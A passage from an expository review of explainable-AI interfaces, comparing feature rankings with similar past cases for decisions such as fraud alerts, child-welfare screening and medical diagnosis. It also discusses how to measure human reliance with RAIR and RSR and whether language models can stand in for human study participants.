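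*Bridging the “retrieval gap”* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers widely believe people are much better at seeing a deep similarity between two situations once they have both in mind. This is a good reason to let software search for similar cases. A search by SHAP values might retrieve a payment that the analyst would never have remembered, because its amount and date are quite different from those of the current one.

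But the analyst still has to recognise how the cases are alike. *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting* notes that people rely on surface features especially when someone else supplies both cases, as a retrieval tool does. When people make their own analogies, the cases often have little in common on the surface. In meetings at biology laboratories, for example, more than half of the analogies were between cases with no obvious surface resemblance.

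Suppose the customer behind the €9,400 transfer had just been on the phone with someone claiming to work for the bank. The tool shows two past payments: €9,350 to a car dealer, sent at the same hour as today's transfer, and €2,100 to a fraudster who had phoned the customer and told them to move their savings. The first looks more like today's transfer, but the second is far more informative. If the bank's data don't record phone calls, only the analyst can connect the two calls.

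Surface resemblance doesn't always determine which past events people recall. Raynal and colleagues had people read short anecdotes about familiar kinds of events, such as making up an excuse, and report any memories that came to mind. In their first experiment, with 133 students, the anecdotes had typical settings, and people mostly recalled events that matched in both setting and structure. The second experiment used anecdotes with unusual settings, such as one about an excuse for not going to an art exhibition. People recalled events with the same structure more often than events with only the same setting.

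The difference seems to arise because people already know the category "excuse", but few have a name for what the fortress and the tumour have in common. A fraud tool might therefore help analysts by naming the pattern behind a past case, such as "caller posing as the bank", though these experiments didn't test that.

### Experts and novices

Experts have more such categories. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* (Devantier, Minda and colleagues, 2009) describes a study in which Chi and colleagues asked people to sort 24 physics problems into groups. Undergraduates grouped the problems by the objects and terms in them, while doctoral students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them. *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* gives the conservation of energy as an example of such a principle.

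Devantier and colleagues found a similar difference in medicine. They described a patient and asked participants which of two others was the better match. One resembled the patient on the surface, such as in age and sex, while the other shared something that mattered for diagnosis or treatment. For example, a patient with severe arthritis and a blind patient would both struggle to inject their own insulin. Medical students chose the medically relevant match less often than endocrinologists did (p = 0.0006), and residents did about as well as the endocrinologists. Only 15 of the 130 students and 11 of the 159 endocrinologists contacted finished the task, along with eight residents, so the groups may not be typical.

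So two users can get very different value from the same past case. In the heartbeat study, one physician judged a beat abnormal although most of its neighbours were normal, because the abnormal neighbours, like the beat itself, lacked a small wave that normally comes before the main spike. A novice who didn't know this wave mattered could only have counted the neighbours, and would have got the wrong answer.

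Researchers disagree about whether experts or beginners are more likely to rely on a single memorable patient. Devantier and colleagues describe two camps. Norman, Brooks and colleagues argue that experts diagnose by recalling specific patients, while beginners rely on general descriptions of diseases. Boshuizen, Schmidt and colleagues argue that beginners recall a recent or exceptional patient, while experts use general descriptions that leave out irrelevant details. If the second camp is right, beginners are more likely than experts to be misled by a vivid past case, and they have a greater need to see the outcomes of a whole group of patients.

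Novices may also gain the most from past cases, because they need little knowledge to see that the model was wrong about both of the similar cases shown. Chen and colleagues report that the five participants who were least accurate on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with past cases. Some of that improvement was probably chance, since people picked for a low score tend to do better the next time. They would have scored higher, at 62.5%, by always following the model.

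Experts seem to benefit more from seeing what is unusual about a case than from seeing what is typical. Sivaraman and colleagues showed some physicians the features in which a patient differed most from similar patients, along with those typical of the group. The researchers chose these features by comparing patients, not by measuring effects on a prediction, so they weren't feature attributions. For one patient, the unusual features included a history of heart valve disease, which seemed to conflict with a recent normal scan. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for further evidence and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. The researchers saw no case in which the typical features influenced a physician's reasoning. A fraud analyst may likewise learn little from a ranking that begins with a large amount and a new payee, which they would have noticed anyway.

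Expertise doesn't guarantee better decisions with a ranking. In the fraud-review experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, professional analysts were no more accurate than the other reviewers (odds ratio 0.94, standard error 0.17), though they took about 12% less time on a typical case. However, the experiment also included data on credit, income and maternal health, where a fraud analyst is a novice. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reviews earlier research in which experts lost their advantage outside their own field. The result is therefore weak evidence of how professionals would do on fraud alerts alone.

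Doctors often use both features and cases when they explain a diagnosis. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) found that a doctor might list the symptoms that support the diagnosis and add that the patient is a typical example of it. The doctors also disliked a system that produced the same types of argument for every patient, because they expected a difficult or ambiguous case to need a different explanation from a simple one.

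## Where each explanation belongs in the interface

A feature ranking or a past case can appear beside the score, over the input, in a separate panel or only on request. Designers can also leave it out of the decision screen and show it only in a tool for training and review. The best place depends mainly on how much time the user has and whether the explanation could mislead them while they decide.

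### Beside the score

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing what makes abuse more or less likely. When the teams first tried the score in a simulated session, they tended to ignore it if it contradicted their intuition.

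Zytek and colleagues designed five displays to accompany the score:

- a table of the features, which screeners call factors, with their SHAP values
- a "sandbox" for changing feature values and watching the score respond
- a timeline of similar past cases
- a chart of each feature's importance in the model as a whole
- a summary of past children with a given score, including how many the authorities removed from home

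The screeners were most interested in the table of factors, so the researchers made it the default view. The screeners already listed "risk factors" and "protective factors" side by side in their discussions, and the researchers added a view that splits the table in the same way. These labels also help prevent screeners from reading a "positive contribution" to the risk score as good for the child, when it means the risk is higher.

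Thirteen screeners then used the tool on real descriptions of suspected abuse, paired with synthetic feature data. They called the table helpful in 91.8% of 73 case analyses, compared with 20.5% for the summary of past scores and 16.4% for the sandbox. They never called the importance chart helpful. Screeners preferred the table to other views of the features, but the study didn't test whether they would prefer it to similar past cases, because the researchers had already left the timeline of those cases out of the tool. The researchers also didn't measure whether the table improved screeners' decisions.

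At first the table listed more than 400 factors, many of which had almost no effect on the score. The final version shows ten, with a button for the rest. Ten is reasonable for a team with several minutes to talk, but four are enough for the €9,400 alert.

The full list should stay easy to open, because experienced users look at it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a tool that predicts the risk of death for dialysis patients and of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. It lists all the features by importance, next to a chart of the patient's risk over time. In screen recordings, nine senior clinicians paged through the list about twice as often as three junior ones. Clicking a feature adds its history to the chart, but several clinicians found the chart messy or overwhelming when it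 showed more than one feature. A fraud tool could similarly chart today's amount against the customer's earlier transfers, showing one feature at a time.

Zytek and colleagues also warn, though they didn't test it, that the order of the table might sway decisions. People tend to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to remember, so a list that starts with protective factors could lead to a different decision from one that starts with risk factors. Sorting by the size of the attribution, regardless of sign, at least avoids always putting the same kind of factor first.

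### Over the input

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and draws on interviews with 12 clinicians about the designs. Many of the interfaces place each attribution next to its feature value. With scans, they usually colour the regions that most influenced the model.

Colouring the input saves the user from looking back and forth, but it can obscure what they need to see. Two of the clinicians raised this problem, and Sheng and colleagues suggest letting users turn the attributions off. For text, it is better to hide them by default, since highlighted words discouraged some of Chen and colleagues' participants from reading the biographies. A payment record is a short table, so its attributions fit in a column beside the values without covering anything.

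### In a separate panel

A past case takes up more room than an attribution because it has its own feature values, score and outcome. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, tested four ways of presenting one. Their software used five features to predict whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit. It showed the nearest neighbour alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in sentences, or with the nearest case that had the opposite outcome. Each of the 89 participants saw every format three times. They rated how informative and convincing it was, and whether they would trust the software in future.

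Adding the opposite case lowered the ratings to 0.3 to 0.4 points below the table's on all three questions, which used five-point scales. Gates and colleagues describe the table as helpful, but neither the table nor the sentences scored significantly higher than the nearest neighbour alone. People can probably spot the differences themselves when there are only five everyday features, but they would find this much harder with thirty.

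The low ratings are a poor reason to leave out the opposite case. The software would get about half of the cases in the study wrong, and nobody told the participants which, so less trust was the right response. Gates and colleagues also describe the hospital study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh, in which opposite cases helped when people thought the recommendation was wrong but made little difference overall. People in that study preferred borderline cases to nearest neighbours for decisions about bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not in the other two fields tested.

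Gates and colleagues also varied how the software collected the details of the case. In two versions, participants answered one question at a time, which let them follow the search as it narrowed. The format made no significant difference to the ratings, so a description of the search method can go behind a link.

Past cases are easiest to compare in columns, with the present case first and each feature in its own row. If the rows follow the feature ranking, the user first sees whether the cases match on the features that mattered most to the model. Each column should also show the model's prediction and the true outcome together, because the clearest warning in Chen and colleagues' study was that the model had been wrong about both neighbours.

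### Letting users change what counts as similar

No distance function will suit every question a user has. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an image search tool built at Google for pathologists. A pathologist enters an image of tissue, and the tool shows similar images from past cases with their diagnoses, but doesn't predict a diagnosis itself. It shows about 15 images per page, far more than the two or three comparables that worked best for house prices and salaries, but people can take in a picture much faster than a column of numbers.

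The search compares embeddings, which are lists of 128 numbers that a neural network computes from each image. Pathologists can refine it in three ways:

1. They can crop the image to the part that matters, and the tool searches for images similar to that part.
2. They can pick useful results, and the tool searches around the average of those images' embeddings.
3. They can move a slider for a medical concept, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer.

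To build a slider, Cai and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of images with and without the concept. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, V, then points towards images with more of it. If the original image has the embedding q, setting the slider to 0.5 makes the tool search around

q′ = q + 0.5V

Some pathologists moved the slider back and forth to see diagnosed tissue with more or less fusion, and judged where the new sample fell between the two grades. About 20 labelled images gave a direction close to the one found with the full set of labels.

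Twelve pathologists each examined three difficult images with these tools and three with an ordinary grid of similar images. They rated the cases they found with the tools as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7, p = 0.025) and reported less effort. Cai and colleagues found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but with so few images per person, they could have detected only a large effect.

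A fraud tool could offer the same control by letting analysts change the weight of a feature. In the simplified fraud example, payment Q was closer to the alert by feature values than payment P, with a distance of 1.00 compared with 1.13. If the analyst decides that the weekday doesn't matter and sets its weight to zero, P's distance falls to 0.80 and P becomes the nearest neighbour.

An analyst who suspects fraud could use that freedom to keep adjusting the weights until most of the neighbours are fraudulent. The screen should therefore keep showing the outcome counts from the original search next to the new ones.

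### On request

According to Sheng and colleagues, several clinical systems hide explanations until the user opens them, which users typically do when they disagree with the model. This saves time, and many people wouldn't read the explanation anyway. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found in experiments that participants often paid little attention to the content of explanations, especially when the AI's suggestion matched their own view.

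Users who agree with a wrong prediction also need a warning, but they have no reason to open an explanation. In Chen and colleagues' study, past cases sometimes led people to correct an answer when both they and the model had been wrong. Hiding the past cases until the user disagrees would lose most of those corrections. A good compromise is to keep a one-line summary on the screen, such as "the model was wrong about two of the three closest payments", and put the details behind a click.

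Research gives little guidance on how much to hide. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people examine three feature-based explanations, either one at a time or all together. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but each had only ten people. Experts were more likely than novices to find that the explanations lacked detail, which is a reason to let users expand them. In *Less or More* (2025), which used very small screens, participants were less satisfied with the AI when short explanations appeared adaptively than when they were always visible, but understood it about equally well either way. That is a reason to let users control what opens and to keep the layout the same from one alert to the next.

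Background information about the model can mostly stay behind a click too. One of the clinicians Sheng and colleagues interviewed reported losing track because of details about the dataset. But three others wanted to see directly where the training data came from, such as whether it came from their own hospital.

### Outside the decision

The Colorado screeners wanted the timeline of similar cases kept out of their decisions. Their training discourages them from judging a family by what happened to families that seem similar, because this can cause bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. Self-fulfilling prophecies are an especially serious concern here because the authorities help produce the outcome. If screeners investigate a family because similar families lost custody of a child, the investigation makes a removal more likely. That removal then enters the case base and makes the next similar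 family look more dangerous.

The search also gave every factor the same weight, although many of them hardly affected the model. Better weights would fix this problem, but not the self-fulfilling prophecy.

County officials thought the timeline would be useful after decisions, when they review unusual predictions, so Zytek and colleagues expanded it to show each child's full history of referrals, investigations and removals on a shared time axis. A reviewer has time to read these histories and can ask why the model scored two children differently. The screeners thought the sandbox would also suit supervisors reviewing past decisions, and that the two overviews of the model would suit training.

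One part of AICare plots a feature's value, its importance and the predicted risk across a sample of patients. Some clinicians liked having this context for an individual patient's values. But one obstetrician said it took a lot of learning and expected engineers to use it to check the model, and another saw its value mainly in research. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the plot is more useful for research than for daily care.

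Other developers do show past cases where users make decisions. *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022), from the medical-record software company Epic, announced a pilot that would show doctors real-world data about similar patients, starting with high blood pressure. Epic planned to begin in a separate portal and later build the information into doctors' normal workflow. Epic now describes a feature that shows, at the point of care, how similar patients responded to the treatments a doctor is considering. The feature helps doctors choose a treatment but doesn't explain a model's prediction.

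Whether to show past cases while an analyst is deciding depends largely on how independent their outcomes are of earlier decisions. When a customer confirms a payment by phone, the bank learns something that doesn't depend on the fraud score, so that payment can safely appear as a past case during the decision. A case whose outcome only records an earlier analyst's opinion is better left for review.

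### Before or after the user decides

Some interfaces hide the model's prediction until the user has entered their own decision. Nine of the 12 clinicians Sheng and colleagues interviewed thought this could help novices in particular, who might otherwise accept the prediction too quickly. Three made an exception for emergencies such as sepsis, where a warning of high risk should appear at once.

Sleep medicine offers some evidence for waiting to show the AI's help. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked arousals (brief interruptions of sleep) in recordings, with the AI's help either from the start or afterwards as a quality check. On measures based on the number of arousals, the quality check improved results about four times as much as help from the start, and it reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points. The AI's transparency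 also mattered most during the quality check. Yet many participants preferred help from the start because they felt it made them faster and more confident.

Having users decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't protect all of them from being misled. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* also answered first, and the longer they had spent on their answer, the less likely they were to change it. But people with no previous knowledge of AI were still easily persuaded to give up a correct answer for a misleading suggestion. Users who hold firmly to their first answer will also resist the model when it is right.

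The intensive-care physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study also thought a list of a patient's unusual features would help only after they had formed their own impression. One physician said they would think harder about an unusual heart rate only if the patient wasn't improving after a first assessment.

A fraud analyst can't form a completely independent view, because the alert shows that the model suspects fraud. The software can still hide the exact score, the ranking and the past cases until the analyst has looked at the payment and clicked "fraud", "legitimate" or "unsure". If this adds ten seconds per alert, an analyst with 200 alerts loses about 33 minutes a day, so a bank might require it only for large payments or new staff. The bank should skip this step when it has only seconds to stop a transfer.

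### A screen for the fraud alert

The screen opens with the €9,400 transfer, the customer's recent payments and the three buttons for a first view. After the analyst clicks one, two lines appear:

"Fraud score 0.81. The average payment scores 0.02."

"Of the 20 closest payments, 11 were legitimate, 6 were fraudulent and 3 have no verified outcome. Across all payments, 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent."

The second line includes the overall rate because 11 legitimate payments out of 17 might otherwise look reassuring. Below it, one table combines the ranking with the three closest verified payments. All the figures are invented:

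| | Effect on today's score | Today | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Raised it by 0.41 | €9,400 | €8,900 | €9,100 | €9,900 |
| Payee | Raised it by 0.33 | New | New | New | New |
| Time | Raised it by 0.09 | 23:10 | 22:10 | 23:40 | 22:30 |
| Age of account | Lowered it by 0.04 | 6 years | 5 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| Current model's score | | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
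| Outcome | | Not yet known | Legitimate, customer confirmed | Fraud, customer reported | Legitimate, customer confirmed |
| Was the model right? | | | No | Yes | No |

The table is small enough to stay open, so an analyst who agrees with the model will still see that it was wrong about two of the three payments. The last row shows this directly, so they don't have to compare scores with outcomes. If all three payments had the same outcome, the software would add the closest payment with the other outcome and label it, for instance, "9th closest", so nobody mistakes it for a typical neighbour.

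Clicking on a feature shows its history for this customer, and clicking on a past payment opens the earlier analyst's notes. The roofer appears only in those notes, so that a memorable story isn't the first thing the analyst reads. The full list of 20 payments, the remaining features and the similarity settings also open with a click.

The buttons at the bottom read "Block", "Release" and "Phone the customer". The third is there because people consider options they see on the screen. For one patient in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI display.

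## Measuring whether the explanation improves decisions

A screen like the one for the €9,400 alert might make analysts more accurate, or it might only make them more willing to follow the model. A bank can find out by testing it on old alerts whose outcomes it knows and the analysts don't. Each alert takes three steps:

1. The analyst looks at the payment and gives a first answer.
2. The software shows the model's advice with the explanation.
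3. The analyst gives a final answer.

The bank also needs a randomly assigned control group that gets the same advice without an explanation. Otherwise it may credit the explanation with the effect of the advice. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who received no AI help, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further.

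It also helps to include a group that sees a meaningless explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Their decisions improved when they saw two nearest neighbours or the words that LIME highlighted, but also when they saw words highlighted at random. A bank could run the same check by showing one group past payments picked at random. If those help as much as the nearest neighbours, the search for similar payments isn't improving decisions.

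### Two reliance rates

If an analyst and the model end up with the same wrong answer, the analyst may have followed the model or may have thought so from the start. The first answer shows which. Schemmer and colleagues used it to define two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

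RSR = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose an analyst works through 20 alerts:

| First answer | Advice | Alerts | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 4 |
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

The RAIR is 2/4 = 0.5 and the RSR is 4/5 = 0.8. The analyst was right 14 times at first and 15 times at the end, while the model was right 13 times. This is complementary performance, by a margin of one correct decision.

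Neither rate means much alone, because someone who always followed the model would have a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and would get 13 alerts right, while someone who always ignored it would have an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, and would get 14 right. Both rates also leave out the alerts in the last row, so a test should separately count how many of those the analyst eventually gets right.

With several analysts, the bank has to decide whether to pool their cases or average their individual rates. Pooling gives more weight to analysts who make more mistakes. For example, if two analysts receive correct advice after every wrong first answer, and one keeps her only wrong answer while the other corrects both of his, the pooled RAIR is 2/3 and the average of their individual rates is 1/2.

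### A trial with birds

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, ran this kind of test with 274 people: 95 online workers, 133 psychology students and 46 others recruited at a university. Each person identified the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. The model was right about seven of them (58%). Participants were told only that it was about as accurate as an average person.

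One group saw the model's answer alone. A second also saw the photograph with SHAP highlights on the pixels that mattered most, the image equivalent of a feature ranking. A third saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, without the birds' names. The fourth saw those neighbours with SHAP highlights.

| | No explanation | Feature highlights | Past cases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
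| Final answers right | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| RAIR | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| RSR | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

All four groups ended up significantly more accurate than they had been at first, and more accurate than the model. The group without explanations had the highest final accuracy, so people didn't need explanations to do better with the model than either did alone.

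The past cases made people more willing to change their answers, whether or not the model was right. Casolin and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw past cases. The pooled groups corrected their mistakes after correct advice more often than the highlights group, by about 17 percentage points (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 32.9). They also gave up correct answers after wrong advice more often than the group without explanations, by about 13 points (95% interval 1.0 to 24.6).

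Several other differences in the table were not significant. Highlights didn't differ reliably from no explanation on either rate, and past cases with highlights didn't differ reliably from past cases alone. The pooled groups' RSR wasn't significantly below that of the highlights group. The comparisons were exploratory, and because groups were pooled, they don't establish either effect for past cases without highlights.

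The individual rates were also noisy. With 12 photographs, a typical participant had about three chances to correct a mistake after correct advice and three to resist wrong advice. Some had none, and Casolin and colleagues gave those people a rate of 50%, which pulls the averages towards 50%. The standard deviations between people ranged from 24 to 37 points. With a standard deviation of 30, a bank would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Casolin and colleagues had about 68 per group. Few banks have enough analysts for that, but each analyst can judge far more than 12 alerts, which makes the individual rates less noisy.

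### Why the trials disagree

Casolin and colleagues report that Wang and Yin found in 2021 that feature-based explanations helped people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, while similar cases did not. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Casolin and colleagues also mention a clinical study and an image study. In the clinical study, Du and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted the advice. In the image study, Humer and colleagues found that only examples helped, and only in identifying wrong advice.

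One likely reason is that the trials showed people different information about past cases. Chen and colleagues showed the true outcome of each case beside the model's prediction, so people could see when the model had been wrong. Casolin and colleagues left out both the outcome and the prediction to keep the information in the two explanations comparable. This made the comparison fairer, but it removed what had helped Chen and colleagues' participants most.

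In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications with no AI, with advice alone, or with advice and one of four explanations. One explanation was a chart of SHAP values, and another was the three nearest neighbours among past cases, shown with the model's predictions but not the actual outcomes. Neither made people significantly more accurate. Without the outcomes, participants could use the neighbours to check whether the model had treated similar applicants consistently, but not whether its predictions were correct.

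Outcomes aren't always necessary, though, if people can see that a past case doesn't fit. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the important pixels. Others also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, so the labels of those images could never contradict the network's.

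On ImageNet, which contains mostly familiar objects and animals, people were right 76.1% of the time with neighbours, 72.4% with only the confidence score, and 72.6% and 73.9% with the two heatmap methods. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. But when people had to tell dog breeds apart, neighbours reduced their accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. Most people can't see the difference between two similar breeds, so pictures of the wrong breed seem to confirm the network's answer.

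Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, also found that similar cases helped people more than listed features when an AI's advice was wrong. People judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a photographed meal. A simulated AI advised them and explained its advice with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When the advice was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the ingredients (p = 0.01). In one example, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with sauce, and the meals it showed clearly didn't match the photo.

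| Trial | Material | What people could check in the past cases | Result with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Table of facts about a person | True outcomes and the model's errors | 71% right, against 61% working alone |
| Cau and Spano | Table of facts about an applicant | The model's other predictions | No significant gain |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Photographs of food | Whether the meals matched | 63% right on the AI's errors, against 48% with ingredients |
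| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet | Photographs of familiar things | Whether the objects matched | 76.1% right, against 72.4% without |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs | Photographs of breeds | Little, without knowing the breeds | 57.2% right, against 61.7% without |
| Casolin and colleagues | Photographs of birds | Little, without the birds' names | More mistakes corrected, more right answers lost |

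The table suggests that past cases help when people can find a reason in them to doubt the model, either an outcome that contradicts it or a visible mismatch. The type of data doesn't explain the results, because there are successes and failures with both tables and images. This interpretation comes from comparing trials that differ in many ways. Testing it properly would require showing people the same past cases with and without their outcomes.

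Explanations that don't fit the model's advice can also mislead people. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify birds before and after seeing advice, with explanations that sometimes didn't fit it. According to Casolin and colleagues, examples that disagreed with the model's answer were particularly deceptive. People may have used the quality of the examples to judge whether to trust the answer. When the prediction was wrong, good examples of the predicted species were more likely to mislead experts. A bank's test should therefore include alerts whose neighbours suggest the wrong answer, to see whether analysts reject good advice because of them.

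People's knowledge of the task also affects how much ranked features help them. Cau and Spano describe a later study by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which people with some knowledge of the subject benefited more from feature contributions than from the other explanations. In the bird trial, the effect of past cases on reliance appeared only among people who were initially at least as accurate as the model. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) reports that clinicians with good AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone, and that the least experienced clinicians gained the most. The support was a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy or images of similar lesions, according to *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. The images replaced a prediction instead of explaining one, so the study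 tested a different use of past cases.

Chen and colleagues also had their participants think aloud, which may have made them study the past cases more closely than they would have at work. Buçinca and colleagues noticed this problem in their own research. Most of the 11 people who thought aloud during the food task preferred explanations based on similar meals, while most of those who worked silently preferred explanations based on ingredients. A bank should have participants work silently in its main test and use thinking aloud only to find out why people decide as they do.

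### How the model's accuracy changes the result

The more often a model is right, the more people gain by following it. An explanation that makes them follow it more can therefore help with one model and do harm with another. If people are right with probability h on their own, the model is right with probability m, and their mistakes are independent, the change in accuracy is roughly

(1 − h) × m × RAIR − h × (1 − m) × (1 − RSR)

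The first term is the gain from corrected mistakes, and the second is the loss from abandoned right answers. For the four groups in the bird trial, the formula comes within one percentage point of the change that Casolin and colleagues measured. Keeping their reliance rates, setting h to 60% and varying the model's accuracy gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Model right | No explanation | Feature highlights | Past cases | Both |
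|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +2.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 | −1.8 |
| 58% | +6.7 | +3.6 | +6.2 | +4.8 |
| 90% | +14.1 | +10.9 | +16.4 | +16.5 |

Showing people past cases leads to better decisions than showing no explanation once the model is right more than about 64% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore make past cases look harmful in one trial and helpful in another, depending on the model's accuracy. Even in the bottom row, where the model is right 90% of the time, people would be right only about 76% of the time. These figures are projections, and actual results could differ because people would probably change how much they relied on a model that was nearly always right.

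In Nguyen and colleagues' study of dog images, how well people did with neighbours depended on the mix of test images. The network had misclassified two thirds of the images, including some that the researchers had altered to fool it. People shown neighbours did badly on that mixture. When the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the network alone. People shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse than the network.

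Researchers include many model errors in their tests because otherwise they would learn little about overreliance. Cau and Spano told participants that their model was 83% accurate, but it was right about only five of the eight applications shown. A bank can also add extra errors to its test if it then weights the results by how often the model is right in use. In the food study, when the advice was correct, participants were right 78% of the time with similar meals and 81% with ingredients. If those figures held, similar meals would be better overall for a model less than 83% accurate, and ingredients for a more accurate one. The gap between 78% and 81% wasn't significant, so the true threshold could be quite different.

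A bank should also weight mistakes by the harm they cause. Missing one €9,400 fraud may do more harm than wrongly delaying ten customers' payments, but a count of right answers gives every mistake the same weight.

### Ratings and other substitutes

A bank that chooses the explanation its analysts prefer could let more errors through, although asking them is easier than measuring their decisions. In the food study, 63% of the people who made real decisions about the meals preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more, but they caught more of the AI's errors when it showed similar meals.

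Another common substitute is to ask people to guess what the model will predict. Buçinca and colleagues gave 183 other people the same meals and explanations, told them the true fat content, and asked what the AI would decide. This time, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. People guessed equally well with both explanations (64%), so the guessing task did not show that one of them was better for catching errors.

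Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal happens because the two tasks require different amounts of effort. People have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, and they prefer the kind that is easier to use. When they make the decision themselves, they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's advice.

Casolin and colleagues also asked participants to guess the model's answers on four more photographs. When the model was wrong and the explanation was good, people who saw past cases guessed its answer correctly more often than people who saw highlights, by 34 percentage points. But the groups that saw past cases had also given up more correct answers when the model was wrong, so being better at predicting its answers didn't mean they were better at judging whether to believe them.

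Automatic scores are an even weaker substitute. Nguyen and colleagues checked three common scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a box a person drew around the object. Their correlations with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

How often people rely on a model doesn't show whether an explanation improved their decisions. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants chose between their own estimate of a house price and the model's. People who had seen feature importance scores chose the model's about as often as those who had seen no explanation, but the two groups could still have differed in how often they chose the more accurate estimate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right.

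*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers and found some invented tasks, such as recommending medicine to aliens. Such tasks let researchers control what people know beforehand, but the results may not carry over to real work. A bank doesn't need invented tasks because it can test explanations on its own old alerts.

### Language models as participants

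In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models can stand in for people in such trials. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five published studies and compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation over all models and studies was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

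In Chen and colleagues' study, one of the five, each language model judged cases in the income task with no advice, with advice and a feature ranking, and with advice and two past cases. All 14 correlations between the models' order of these conditions and the human order were positive, averaging 0.67. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because, with only three conditions, a random order has a 50% chance of scoring at least 0.5, the correlation when one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. Nine models scored 0.5, and four reproduced the human order exactly.

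The order of the conditions by human performance is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues' participants did almost equally well alone and with ranked features, and the small gap could easily be due to chance. A language model that reversed those two conditions might still have predicted people's performance correctly.

The language models did so well on the biography task without advice that explanations had little room to help, so Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. This problem will grow as models improve, because a participant who already knows the answers can't show which explanation helps someone who doesn't. In another study, where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data, two recent Claude models came closer to reversing the human order of explanations than to matching it.

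According to Kenny and colleagues, testing a language model in place of people should still show which explanation helps people more, as long as the model's errors for the two explanations differ by less than the real gap between them. Suppose people are right 71% of the time with past cases and 61% with ranked features, a gap of 10 points. If the model's results are 5 points too high for past cases and 12 too high for ranked features, they are 76% and 73%, and the order is still correct. If the second error is 20 points, the result for ranked features is 81%, and the order is reversed.

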